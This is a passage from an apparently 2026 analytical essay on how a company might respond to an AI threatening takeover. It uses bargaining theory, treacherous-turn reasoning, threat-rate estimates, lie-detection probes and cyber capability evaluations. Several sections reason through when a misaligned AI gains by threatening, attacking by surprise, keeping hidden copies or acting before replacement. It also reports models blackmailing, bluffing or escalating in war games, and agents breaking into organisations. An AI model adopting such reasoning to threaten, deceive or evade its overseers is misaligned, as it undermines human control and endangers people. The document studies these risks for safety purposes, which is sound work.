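If the company can't find out which type it faces, it has to choose an offer that makes sense on average. As before, suppose a conflict destroys a fifth of the stake, and the AI's chance of winning is 60% if it is strong and 5% if it is weak. Assume also that the AI knows its type, can only accept or refuse, and accepts an offer that just matches what it could expect from fighting.

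Only two offers are worth considering. An offer of 0.48 satisfies both types. An offer of 0.04 satisfies the weak type, but the strong type refuses it and fights. Anything in between gives the weak type more than necessary and still fails to satisfy the strong one. The table gives humans' expected share.

| Offer to the AI | If the AI is weak | If the AI is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
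| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

The low offer gains humans 0.44 if the AI is weak and loses them 0.20 if it is strong. They do better with the low offer unless the chance that the AI is strong exceeds 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.20), or about 69%. On these numbers, a company might do better to make the low offer even if it thought the takeover threat was probably real.

That answer depends on valuing a takeover at 0 for humans, as if they could lose nothing more than the stake. Most people would consider a permanent loss of control much worse. If they value a takeover at −5, a conflict with a strong AI is worth 0.32 + 0.6 × (−5) = −2.68 to them. The low offer then loses them 3.20 if the AI is strong, and the threshold falls to about 12%. If they value a takeover at −50, the threshold falls to 1.4%.

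The choice therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure, and people with different views of how bad a takeover would be can reasonably disagree about what to offer, even given the same evidence. A company that counts only its own losses will also gamble more readily than everyone else would like, since a takeover would affect people who have no say in the negotiation. The company may also be unable to make the high offer, because it can promise a share of its own computers but not 48% of humanity's future.

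The calculation also assumes that the AI is right about its type. A weak AI that mistakenly believes it is strong will refuse the low offer and fight. Humans will probably win, but if they value a takeover at −5, the conflict is worth only 0.51 to them. They would have kept 0.52 by making the AI a higher offer, as though its threat were real.

### Why an AI's strength is unusually hard to estimate

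To use either threshold, the company must estimate the chance that its AI is strong. Goldstein gives seven reasons why an AI's strength would be harder to judge than a human enemy's. The evidence he cites goes up to 2024, so the incidents and experiments reported in 2026 are a useful check on his reasons.

His first reason is that researchers are bad at measuring what AI systems can do, and that test scores don't show how likely a system is to win a conflict. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this, because a score for how well one agent could break into computers would not have helped anyone predict how many agents would work together.

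Two of the reasons are that conflicts over data and control of the internet have few precedents, and that humans and AIs have never fought a war. The first is now somewhat weaker, because systems made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations in 2026, so there is some record of what AI agents can do to other people's networks. The second still holds. The agents in those incidents weren't trying to take lasting control of anything, and nobody was trying to stop them from doing so, so the incidents provide evidence about the early steps of a takeover but almost none about the last ones.

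Goldstein also expects AIs to have an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses compared with humans. A biological weapon, for example, would not harm a computer. The July attack suggests another oddity, since the agents were capable enough to break into another company but left investigators a long trail of messages. They may have been poor at hiding, or they may not have cared. The company would need to know which, because an AI preparing a takeover would care about hiding.

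The claim that AI systems are uninterpretable needs more qualification. Goldstein argues that their plans emerge from training, so developers have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals. Yet investigators of the July attack suggested a motive, and models in simulations have written down their reasons for misconduct. The company can learn a good deal from such records if they are truthful, but an AI that is negotiating has more reason to make them misleading.

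Evidence from 2026 supports his worry that AIs behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in their tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, passed Anthropic's blackmail test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations. A takeover attempt would be an unfamiliar situation for any AI.

The last of the seven reasons is speed. Goldstein imagines AIs making decisions in nanoseconds, which would make the course of a conflict hard to predict. Agents built on language models are far slower, because they write out their reasoning and wait for programs to run. Even so, the July attack had ended before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

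Most of the reasons therefore hold up, at least in part. But a difficult estimate need not cause disagreement, because both sides might be equally unsure and settle on similar odds. Goldstein doubts they would, partly because he expects humans to be overconfident. Many people doubt that an AI could ever be a real agent, and he thinks some will go on seeing AIs as docile servants long after that stops being true. These people would put their own chance of victory at 100%. With d at 0.2, they should offer no more than 0.2, which isn't enough for any AI that puts its chances above 25%. They might offer nothing at all, because they don't believe there is anyone to bargain with.

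There is some sign of this attitude in 2026. Transformer describes bargaining with AI as still far outside what the general public takes seriously. But people can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who has just read about 700 agents attacking a company may think an AI is much stronger than it is, and so be easy to bluff. The AI may also overestimate its own strength, and it can't test that estimate without taking most of the risk.

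### Whether better negotiations would help

So far the company has made a single offer. It might do better with several rounds of talks, or with a neutral mediator who hears each side in private and then proposes terms. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) surveys what economists have proved about such arrangements, including that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the balance of power is uncertain and conflict wouldn't harm the two sides too much.

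The procedure must give a strong AI at least as much as the AI could expect from fighting. If the AI can get this merely by saying that it is strong, a weak AI will say so too, and humans will end up giving every AI the strong AI's share. When strong AIs are rare, humans would rather fight than agree to that. The only alternative is for a claim of strength to carry some risk of conflict. A weak AI would probably lose a conflict, so it may prefer to admit its weakness and take a smaller share safely. The AI's choice then reveals its type, but only because claiming to be strong sometimes leads to a fight.

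Baliga and Sjöström treat the cost of conflict as a fixed amount for each side. If h is the chance that the AI is strong, peace can't be guaranteed when

total cost to both sides < (1 − h) × (strong AI's chance of winning − weak AI's chance).

If the costs add up to 0.2 and the two chances are still 60% and 5%, this is true whenever the company puts the chance of a strong AI below about 64%. The formula also gives a minimum risk of conflict. If there is a 10% chance that the AI is strong, any procedure that both sides would accept leaves at least a 62% chance of conflict with a strong AI, or 6% overall. If the AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, the overall minimum rises to 21%.

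These results rest on simplifying assumptions: each side acts as a single party, the stake is perfectly divisible, the winner takes all of it, and either side can walk away and fight. The proof also assumes that the two sides can sign a binding treaty and that neither gains by striking first. A real AI and company couldn't count on either of these two conditions, so their position is probably worse than the theory suggests. The proof further assumes that the AI can't prove its strength. This could make the theory too pessimistic, because verifiable evidence could remove the uncertainty that causes the problem.

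Uncertainty about motives does much less damage. Suppose everyone agreed that the AI had a 5% chance of winning, but the company didn't know how much the AI feared being deleted. However small that fear was, the AI would do better to accept 5% of the stake than to fight. Baliga and Sjöström show that in such cases a mediator can always prevent a fight by proposing to divide the stake in proportion to strength. So the company may gain more from learning what its AI could do than exactly how much it fears deletion.

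The condition that conflict isn't too damaging may also fail when the conflict is a takeover. In the table, with a takeover valued at −5, humans keep 0.52 if they give every AI 0.48, while fighting is worth at most 0.51 to them, even against an AI they know to be weak. A mediator could propose 0.48 and both sides would accept, so peace can be guaranteed. But a weak AI would then get twelve times what it could expect from fighting, and if humans thought the AI had less than a 12% chance of being strong, they would still do better on average to refuse those terms and offer 0.04.

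### An AI too strong to bargain with

A common objection to this approach is that a vastly more powerful AI wouldn't negotiate with humans, just as people don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. Goldstein makes this comparison himself and accepts the point. He restricts his argument to a wide "middle" range of power, in which AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but weak enough to lose something in a conflict.

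The formula still produces a deal outside that range, but the deal is nearly worthless. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and a conflict would destroy only 1% of the stake, the AI will accept no less than about 98%, and humans should be willing to give up 99%. They would be negotiating over the last one or two per cent, and the AI might reasonably decide that this wasn't worth the trouble of talking or of keeping its promise afterwards.

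*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a model in which humans can influence an AI either by providing resources, such as labour and chips, or by imposing costs on it. In this model, an AI would be outside the middle range if it could make its own chips and people could no longer impose costs that mattered to it, because humans would then have nothing to bargain with. The company's AI probably isn't in that position as long as it runs on the company's machines and has to ask for more.

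*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result, that conflict can be the only stable outcome even between rational parties. In its game, humans either trust the AI or try to stop it first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would do at least as well by fighting humans who trust it as by cooperating with them, the humans expect betrayal and act first. But the humans in this game can't offer the AI anything. An offer large enough to make cooperation the AI's better choice would remove this condition for conflict, provided that both sides knew how large it had to be, which brings back the problem of estimating the AI's strength.

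The middle range may be narrower than Goldstein thinks, and an AI might not stay in it for long. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects would improve drastically once it could do all the work of AI research and development. That work requires some of the same skills as planning a takeover, and an AI doing it would gain power while humans lost oversight of it. A company whose AI is approaching this point could begin negotiating with a weak AI and finish with a strong one, so it would need to estimate the AI's strength again before signing anything, even if its first estimate was good.

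## What the making of a threat reveals

The company learns almost nothing from the model's claim to be strong, but some people would take the threat itself as proof that the model is weak. They would argue that an AI able to take over would gain more by doing so than by bargaining, and wouldn't warn the people who might stop it. If so, only AIs that can't take over would threaten to, and the company could refuse the request for computing power without testing anything.

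### The treacherous turn

The argument borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn". According to *Treacherous Turn*, a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, Bostrom's AI cooperates while it is weak, because it gains from trading with others and can't yet stop its operators from shutting it down. Once it is too strong to stop, it can take what it used to trade for, and it strikes without warning to pursue its own values.

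Redwood Research points out another reason for an AI to keep quiet. Negotiating is riskier for the AI than for the humans, because they may learn its secrets, while the AI forgets the conversation by default.

However, an AI that behaved exactly as Bostrom describes would never threaten anyone, because it would be friendly until it was strong and then strike. The misaligned model in Redwood Research's scenario is weak, and it also makes no threats. It finds several security holes in its data centre, decides that none offers a good enough route to power to justify the risk of discovery, and goes on working. The treacherous turn is therefore a reason to expect few threats from weak and strong AIs alike. If a model of either kind does make a threat, the company needs some other explanation for it.

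### Whether a strong AI would rather act than bargain

An AI that was certain to win would have little reason to bargain, but a strong AI that is unsure of winning may prefer a deal. The strong type in the last example had only a 60% chance of winning, and a conflict would destroy a fifth of the stake, so an attempt was worth 48% of the stake to it. Unless it likes to gamble, it would rather have a guaranteed half.

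But if the AI saw only an even chance that the company would keep its word, the company would have to promise it 96% of the stake. An AI that doesn't trust anyone may therefore act even when it is far from certain of success.

The AI also has to compare making a threat with attacking by surprise. For simplicity, this example ignores the damage from a conflict and assumes that full control is worth 100 to the AI and failure is worth nothing. The strong type has a 60% chance of taking control if it attacks without warning, but only 40% once it has alerted the company. It could ask for a concession worth 70 and attack if the company refused. Making this threat is better than a surprise attack only if the company is more than two-thirds likely to give in.

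The weak type has only a 5% chance of taking over even with surprise, so its best alternative to a threat is to carry on with its job, which is worth 15. If a company that refused the threat would then delete the AI, the AI should make the threat when the company has more than about a 21% chance of giving in. The argument is right that a weak AI has less to lose by revealing itself, so a lower chance of success is enough to justify a threat.

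The strong type may not have time to wait for a better opportunity. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of taking over now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is an 80% chance that the company will have replaced it by then. Waiting then gives it only a 12% chance. Goldstein describes similar pressure on a declining state, which may attack before its rival grows too strong. Some scholars think Germany's fear of Russia's growing power helped start the First World War. Goldstein worries about humans attacking AIs that are getting stronger, but a model facing replacement is also in decline. It might make a threat while it still can, especially if its chances of success are too low to make an attempt attractive.

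The model would have less reason to hurry if it expected its successor to share its goals. Redwood Research thinks shared goals are unlikely if training produces misaligned goals roughly at random, and nearly rules them out for an AI that cares about itself.

An economic objection is that seizing everything may be bad business. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI so strong that people can neither punish it nor escape from it. People who lose everything have little reason to go on producing, so the AI has to choose between stealing everything and taking a moderate amount each year, which Thompson calls taxation. Stealing gives it S in the first year and a much smaller amount, s, in every later year. Taxation gives it T every year. If it values each year's takings at a fraction δ of the previous year's, it prefers taxation when

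δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI will tax people as long as it values next year's takings at least two-thirds as highly as this year's.

This weakens the argument less than it seems to. An AI that taxes people who can't resist has already taken over, even if it leaves them enough to live on. Thompson finds that such an AI never trades with them, because taxing them always yields more. His result is a reason to hope that people would survive a takeover, but it gives the AI no reason to bargain before one.

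Two of his other cases are closer to the company's position. If people can punish theft and would find it worthwhile, the AI trades. If the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, people can produce just enough to live on. A patient enough AI will then pay them in advance to produce more, since it can't seize goods that don't exist yet. A company's engineers could similarly refuse to build the next data centre. But these cases explain why an AI might pay for what it wants, not why it would threaten people to get it without paying.

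Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that expects the company to replace it within months. A model with only an even chance of being around next year can't value next year's takings at more than half of this year's. In the example, that is too little to stop it from stealing everything.

The argument also depends on bargaining and taking over being alternatives. The model in the example is asking for computing power, which would help it take over later. If a strong type could raise its chance of success from 60% to 80% by getting a concession first, it might threaten because it intended to take over.

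A comparison with blackmail supports the argument better. In Anthropic's experiment, Alex could gain little from its secret except by making a threat. A successful takeover would give an AI what it wants without anyone's agreement, so an AI capable of one would need some reason to threaten first. But a threat to destroy the company's research is like blackmail, because an AI that could destroy the research would usually gain nothing by doing so, and would therefore have more reason to threaten.

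### What it costs to alert the defenders

A threat gives the company a chance to change passwords, cut connections and shut the model down. How much this hurts the AI depends on how far its plan relies on surprise. An AI that still has to get a copy of itself off the company's computers loses a great deal by making a threat, while one that already has copies on a hundred machines around the world may lose very little.

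This can reverse the earlier result, making the strong type more willing to threaten than the weak type. Suppose that alerting the company cuts the strong type's chance only from 60% to 58%, instead of to 40%. The strong type should then make the threat if the company is more than about 17% likely to give in, whereas the weak type still needs about 21%.

The AI may also have lost the advantage of surprise before it makes a threat. If engineers have just found one of its hidden copies, it gives away little by threatening them. The company should therefore look at what happened shortly before the message arrived. A threat that follows such a discovery is weaker evidence of a bluff than an unprompted one.

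### How often each type makes threats

To estimate how likely a threatening model is to be strong, the company needs to know how often strong AIs make takeover threats and how often weak ones do. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is strong. Out of 10,000 models like it, 500 would be strong and 9,500 weak. If 2% of the strong models and 10% of the weak ones make threats, 10 strong models and 950 weak ones would do so. The chance that a threatening model is strong is then 10 in 960, or about 1%. The table shows how this chance changes with the percentage of strong AIs that make threats.

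| Strong AIs that threaten | Weak AIs that threaten | Chance that a threatening AI is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 10% | 14% |

Arguing that a takeover threat must be a bluff amounts to claiming that the first row is correct. If both types make threats equally often, the company learns nothing about the AI's strength from the threat. If strong AIs make them more often, the company should take the threat as a sign of strength.

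Only the ratio between the two rates matters. If 0.2% of strong AIs and 1% of weak ones made threats, the answer would still be about 1%, although threats would be much rarer.

The differences in the table are large enough to change what the company should do. In the earlier choice between a high offer and a low one, humans who valued a takeover at −5 did better with the high offer once the chance of a strong AI passed about 12%. For those who valued it at −50, the threshold was only 1.4%. Both groups should therefore make the high offer when the chance is 14%, and neither should when it is 1%.

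By the same calculation, the company learns little when a model makes no threat. If 2% of strong AIs and 10% of weak ones make threats, a model that makes none has a 5.4% chance of being strong, barely above the original 5%.

Nobody knows how often strong or weak AIs would make threats. As far as anyone can tell, no AI has yet been the strong type, so there are no threats from strong AIs to count. For weak ones, the nearest evidence is Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which blackmail rates varied enormously between models. Later training brought the rate for Claude models down to zero. Similar training might also reduce takeover threats, but it might not do so equally in both types.

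The rates could also change with models' training data. Redwood Research expects an AI to propose a deal only if something has brought the possibility to its attention. Redwood also warns that models trained on news of such deals might ask for one without being able to keep their side of it. They might do so because they sometimes adopt a persona that thinks it unjust not to pay AIs, or for no particular reason. Models trained on a lot of text about AI takeover might make empty threats for similarly weak reasons.

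What a threat reveals also depends on how companies respond to threats. If every company assumed that takeover threats were bluffs, a weak AI that knew this would have nothing to gain by bluffing. The remaining threats would come from AIs with some other reason to make them, and a strong AI that would have accepted a deal might attack instead. If companies began making concessions, bluffs would become more common. It is therefore safest to assume that a threat is a bluff when few people act on that assumption.

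### Whether models do what they announce

Experiments can at least show whether models bluff when they have the chance. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then publicly signaled its intentions and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

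Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled 72–75% of the time, and Gemini did so only half the time. Models often did more than they had announced, so a mismatch wasn't always a bluff. Of Claude's low-level actions, 13% were milder than its signals and 3% were more aggressive. Of its high-level actions, none were milder and 60% were more aggressive.

Payne appears to group those figures by the action Claude took, so a grave threat followed by a mild action would count as low-level. If so, the figures don't show that Claude never bluffed when the stakes were high. They do show that models sometimes understate what they are about to do, which is a danger for a company that assumes a model will do nothing worse than it threatens.

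GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six out of eight when there was one. In one game with a deadline, it had repeatedly signalled stronger action than it took. Just before the deadline, Gemini cited this record and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. But GPT-5.2 chose a wide nuclear campaign, which one of the game's random accidents then escalated to full-scale nuclear war. A company that had seen its model make empty threats for months could make the same mistake as Gemini, particularly just before replacing the model.

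Threats seldom worked in these games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves whose aftermath Payne could observe, and more often escalated in turn. The few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would follow through. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Payne's deadlines came with particular scenarios, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. The models were also playing fictional leaders, and may have drawn on the enormous amount written about the Cold War. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that all the games were in English, and asks whether associations in other languages might encourage restraint.

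More importantly, the game gave both sides nuclear weapons, so each model had to work out whether its opponent would use them, but not whether its opponent had any. In a takeover threat, the company doesn't know whether its model has the power it claims, and the model may not know either.

### Threats that the AI wrongly believes

A weak AI that threatens a takeover may sincerely think it is strong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on how well models judge their own abilities, with models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

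In the first, they gave models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success on each before attempting it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models seemed to be improving.

In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost it $1 for a wrong one. They chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them, and it could see the results of its earlier contracts. All the models remained overconfident even after failing repeatedly, but some made better decisions with experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, roughly the right proportion,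 while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

In the third, ten models worked on longer programming tasks, using software tools up to 70 times per task and giving a new estimate after every use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a task. Models that wrote out their reasoning gave no better estimates than the others.

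An older Anthropic paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), is more encouraging. It reports that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, so answers they rated 80% likely to be correct were correct about 80% of the time. Researchers could also train models to predict which questions they could answer. These predictions became less reliable on new kinds of task, and a takeover would be a new kind of task for any AI.

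Overconfidence about single steps matters more in a long plan. If a model estimates an 80% chance of success at each of five independent steps, but the true chance is 70%, it will estimate a 33% chance for the whole plan when the true figure is 17%. If it also behaves as the Sonnet models did, its confidence may rise while the attempt is failing.

These results don't show how models would judge their chances of taking over. Barkan and colleagues tested only programming, had no human results for comparison, and in two of the experiments had to stop models from reasoning before they gave an estimate. They also warn that calibration could improve rapidly. Still, the errors all went in one direction, so a mistaken threat is a serious possibility.

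A mistaken threat may also be more dangerous than a bluff. Barkan and colleagues found that models made roughly rational decisions given their inflated estimates. In the earlier example, full control was worth 100 to the model, failure −10 and its job 15, and its dislike of deception took 5 off the value of trying. An attempt was therefore worthwhile if its chance of success was above about 27%. A model that believed it had a 30% chance but really had 5% would go ahead and probably fail, but it might do a lot of damage first.

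### Reading the AI's beliefs

The company might try to find out whether the model believes its own threat. One method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers record them while the model makes honest and dishonest statements, and train a simple program called a probe to tell the two apart. Barkan and colleagues mention related work that uses activations to infer how confident a model is, which could help the company recognise a mistaken threat as well as a bluff.

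It is hard to know whether a probe would work on a real takeover threat. To test a probe, researchers need known lies, usually ones they have told the model to tell or have set up in an experiment. A probe that does well on these may have learned to recognise role-play or an instruction to deceive, rather than lying. There are no known examples of a model bluffing about a takeover on its own initiative, so the company couldn't infer from a high score on the available lies how often the probe would be wrong about a real threat.

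The company can also read the model's written reasoning. The private reasoning in Payne's games was often revealing, as when Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". But even frank reasoning can be a poor guide to what a model will do. GPT-5.2 noted that opponents might treat its restraint as weakness, then stayed restrained. A model that expects the company to read its reasoning may not be frank.

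Some evidence suggests that models' reports about themselves can be informative. In the contract experiment, models' stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts they accepted. However, those models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, whereas a model making a threat does.

Even a perfect lie detector would not show whether the model is strong, because the model could sincerely believe its threat and be wrong. Suppose that after receiving the threat, the company thinks there is a 14% chance that the model is strong, a 43% chance that it is bluffing and a 43% chance that it is mistaken. If the detector shows that the model is sincere, this rules out a bluff, but the chance that the model is strong rises only to about 25%, leaving a 75% chance that it is mistaken. The same result from a detector that was right 90% of the time, for both lies and sincere statements, would raise the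 chance that the model is strong to about 23%, so most of the remaining uncertainty does not come from the detector's errors.

A finding that the model was lying would be more useful. With the 90% detector, it would cut the chance that the model is a strong type from 14% to about 3%. Humans who valued a takeover at −5 could then safely make the low offer, though those who valued it at −50 still could not.

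The company would probably get more from a lie detector by asking what the model has already done. The model may know for certain whether it has copied itself to an outside server or has the password to the backup system. A sincere "no" wouldn't settle the question, because one copy of a model may not know what another copy has done. But if the model sincerely says that there is a copy on a particular server, engineers can look for it.

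## What capability tests can show about takeover

The company can test the model's abilities by giving it tasks, rather than relying on the model's own claims. Developers and governments already do this for dangerous skills such as hacking. A model that is bargaining may have reasons to underperform or cheat, but we assume for now that it does neither.

### How testers build an evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a way an AI could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network and taking control of it. The testers split this into tasks that a model can attempt safely. They give the model the tools a real attacker would have, usually through a scaffold, which is software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. They then try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, for example by rewording the instructions,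 allowing more time or training the model on similar tasks. Finally, they compare the result with what human experts can do, or with a threshold they chose beforehand.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built one of the best-known capability tests, "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a simulated attack on a company by someone already inside its network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

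The token limit can affect the result as much as the model does. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over several years. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks with that limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so the limit, rather than a missing skill, had caused its lower score on that task.

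Carlsmith lists other ordinary ways for an evaluation to go wrong. The benchmark may contain mistakes, the testers may lack the right data to train the model to show a skill, or they may not know which skills to look for.

### Breaking into a simulated company

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

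A small improvement in reliability could explain this jump. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need a 96.3% chance of success per step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and the model can often try again, so these aren't estimates of its actual reliability. But testing steps separately can miss an improvement that doubles the chance of completing the whole attack, because telling 96% from 98% on a single step would take hundreds of runs.

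The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and models weren't penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI's next major result came on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports on a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network as having separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on the machines to block attacks. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details. They had to recover a scrambled form of the password that controlled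 the research section, without being told how.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's cybersecurity simulation in all 12 of its runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, while an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

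In AISI's test, a mistake in the router's settings let the models make connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they didn't have to break in from outside. This makes the result less relevant to an outside attacker, but it is almost as relevant to the company in the example, because its model already works inside the network.

For that company, a bigger limitation is that the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to the attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened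 organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Such safeguards mainly stop people from using a model to attack others. Some are filters outside the model, which a company could keep running against its own model as long as the model couldn't get around them. A model's training to refuse dangerous requests is less reassuring, because a model could try to take over without being asked.

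### Copying itself and working for days

To escape its developer's control, a model would also have to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running. AISI has tested some of the skills this requires. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, ending in 2025, but cautions that models might not do as well under real conditions. These results predate all the models that finished AISI's simulated attacks.

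A takeover would probably also involve work that lasts for days or weeks. METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

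To estimate a horizon, METR plots a model's success rate against the length of the tasks and finds where the curve falls to 50%. This works well if the model fails at many of the longer tasks. But according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less. If a model completes nearly all of them, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and small changes in the assumed shape of the curve can change the estimate a lot. AISI had the same problem with its shorter hacking tasks. The longest took 12 hours, and without the token limit the best models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

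Comparing horizons can also be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For these systems, a task that took a human 30 minutes was not much harder than one that took 2 minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

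Models did worse at tasks that required judgement. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real work has also been harder for AI agents. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to company figures summarised in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An agent with a time horizon of a week should do much better. Researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, so the figures aren't a clean measure of ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real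 work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that time horizons badly overstate what models can do in practice.

Naam may be right about office work, but a takeover would include both tasks with immediate feedback and tasks that require judgement. A model trying to break into a server gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded, much as it does in a benchmark. Deciding whether the security team is suspicious, or whether a human accomplice will stay loyal, is more like the judgement tasks that models still do badly. Current models may therefore be much better at the early, technical parts of a takeover than at the rest.

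### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

If a model breaks into a simulated network without cheating, it has the skill to do so under those conditions. Later failures would show only that it is less reliable than it first seemed, not that it lacks the skill. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs suggest that it is also quite reliable on Zero Energy, since a model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time.

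A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. For example, in its first attempts in April, Mythos Preview couldn't finish AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which targets the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network. The later version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

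Bad luck can also explain a failure. A model with a 26% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures can't rule out that a model succeeds one time in four. The company can reduce this uncertainty by running the test more times. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 1%, it would need about 300 failures in a row. At $168 a run, that is about $50,000, which a large AI company can easily afford.

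Poor elicitation is harder to deal with. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a certain skill, and a 70% chance that its test would reveal the skill if the model has it. A failed test lowers the first estimate from 50% to 23%. Running the same test 300 times might not lower it much further, because whatever hid the skill the first time would probably hide it again. The company would learn more by changing the tools, the instructions or the budget.

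A model's failure on a test is also better evidence that it lacks the capability if another model has passed the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are more informative than failures on a network nobody had broken into, because the Astra models showed that the task was possible with the tools and access AISI provided. However, a different scaffold might have suited Sol better.

AISI calls the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The same is true of nearly every capability test, because better tools, more tokens or help from a human could improve a model's score.

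### Arguing that a model is unable to take over

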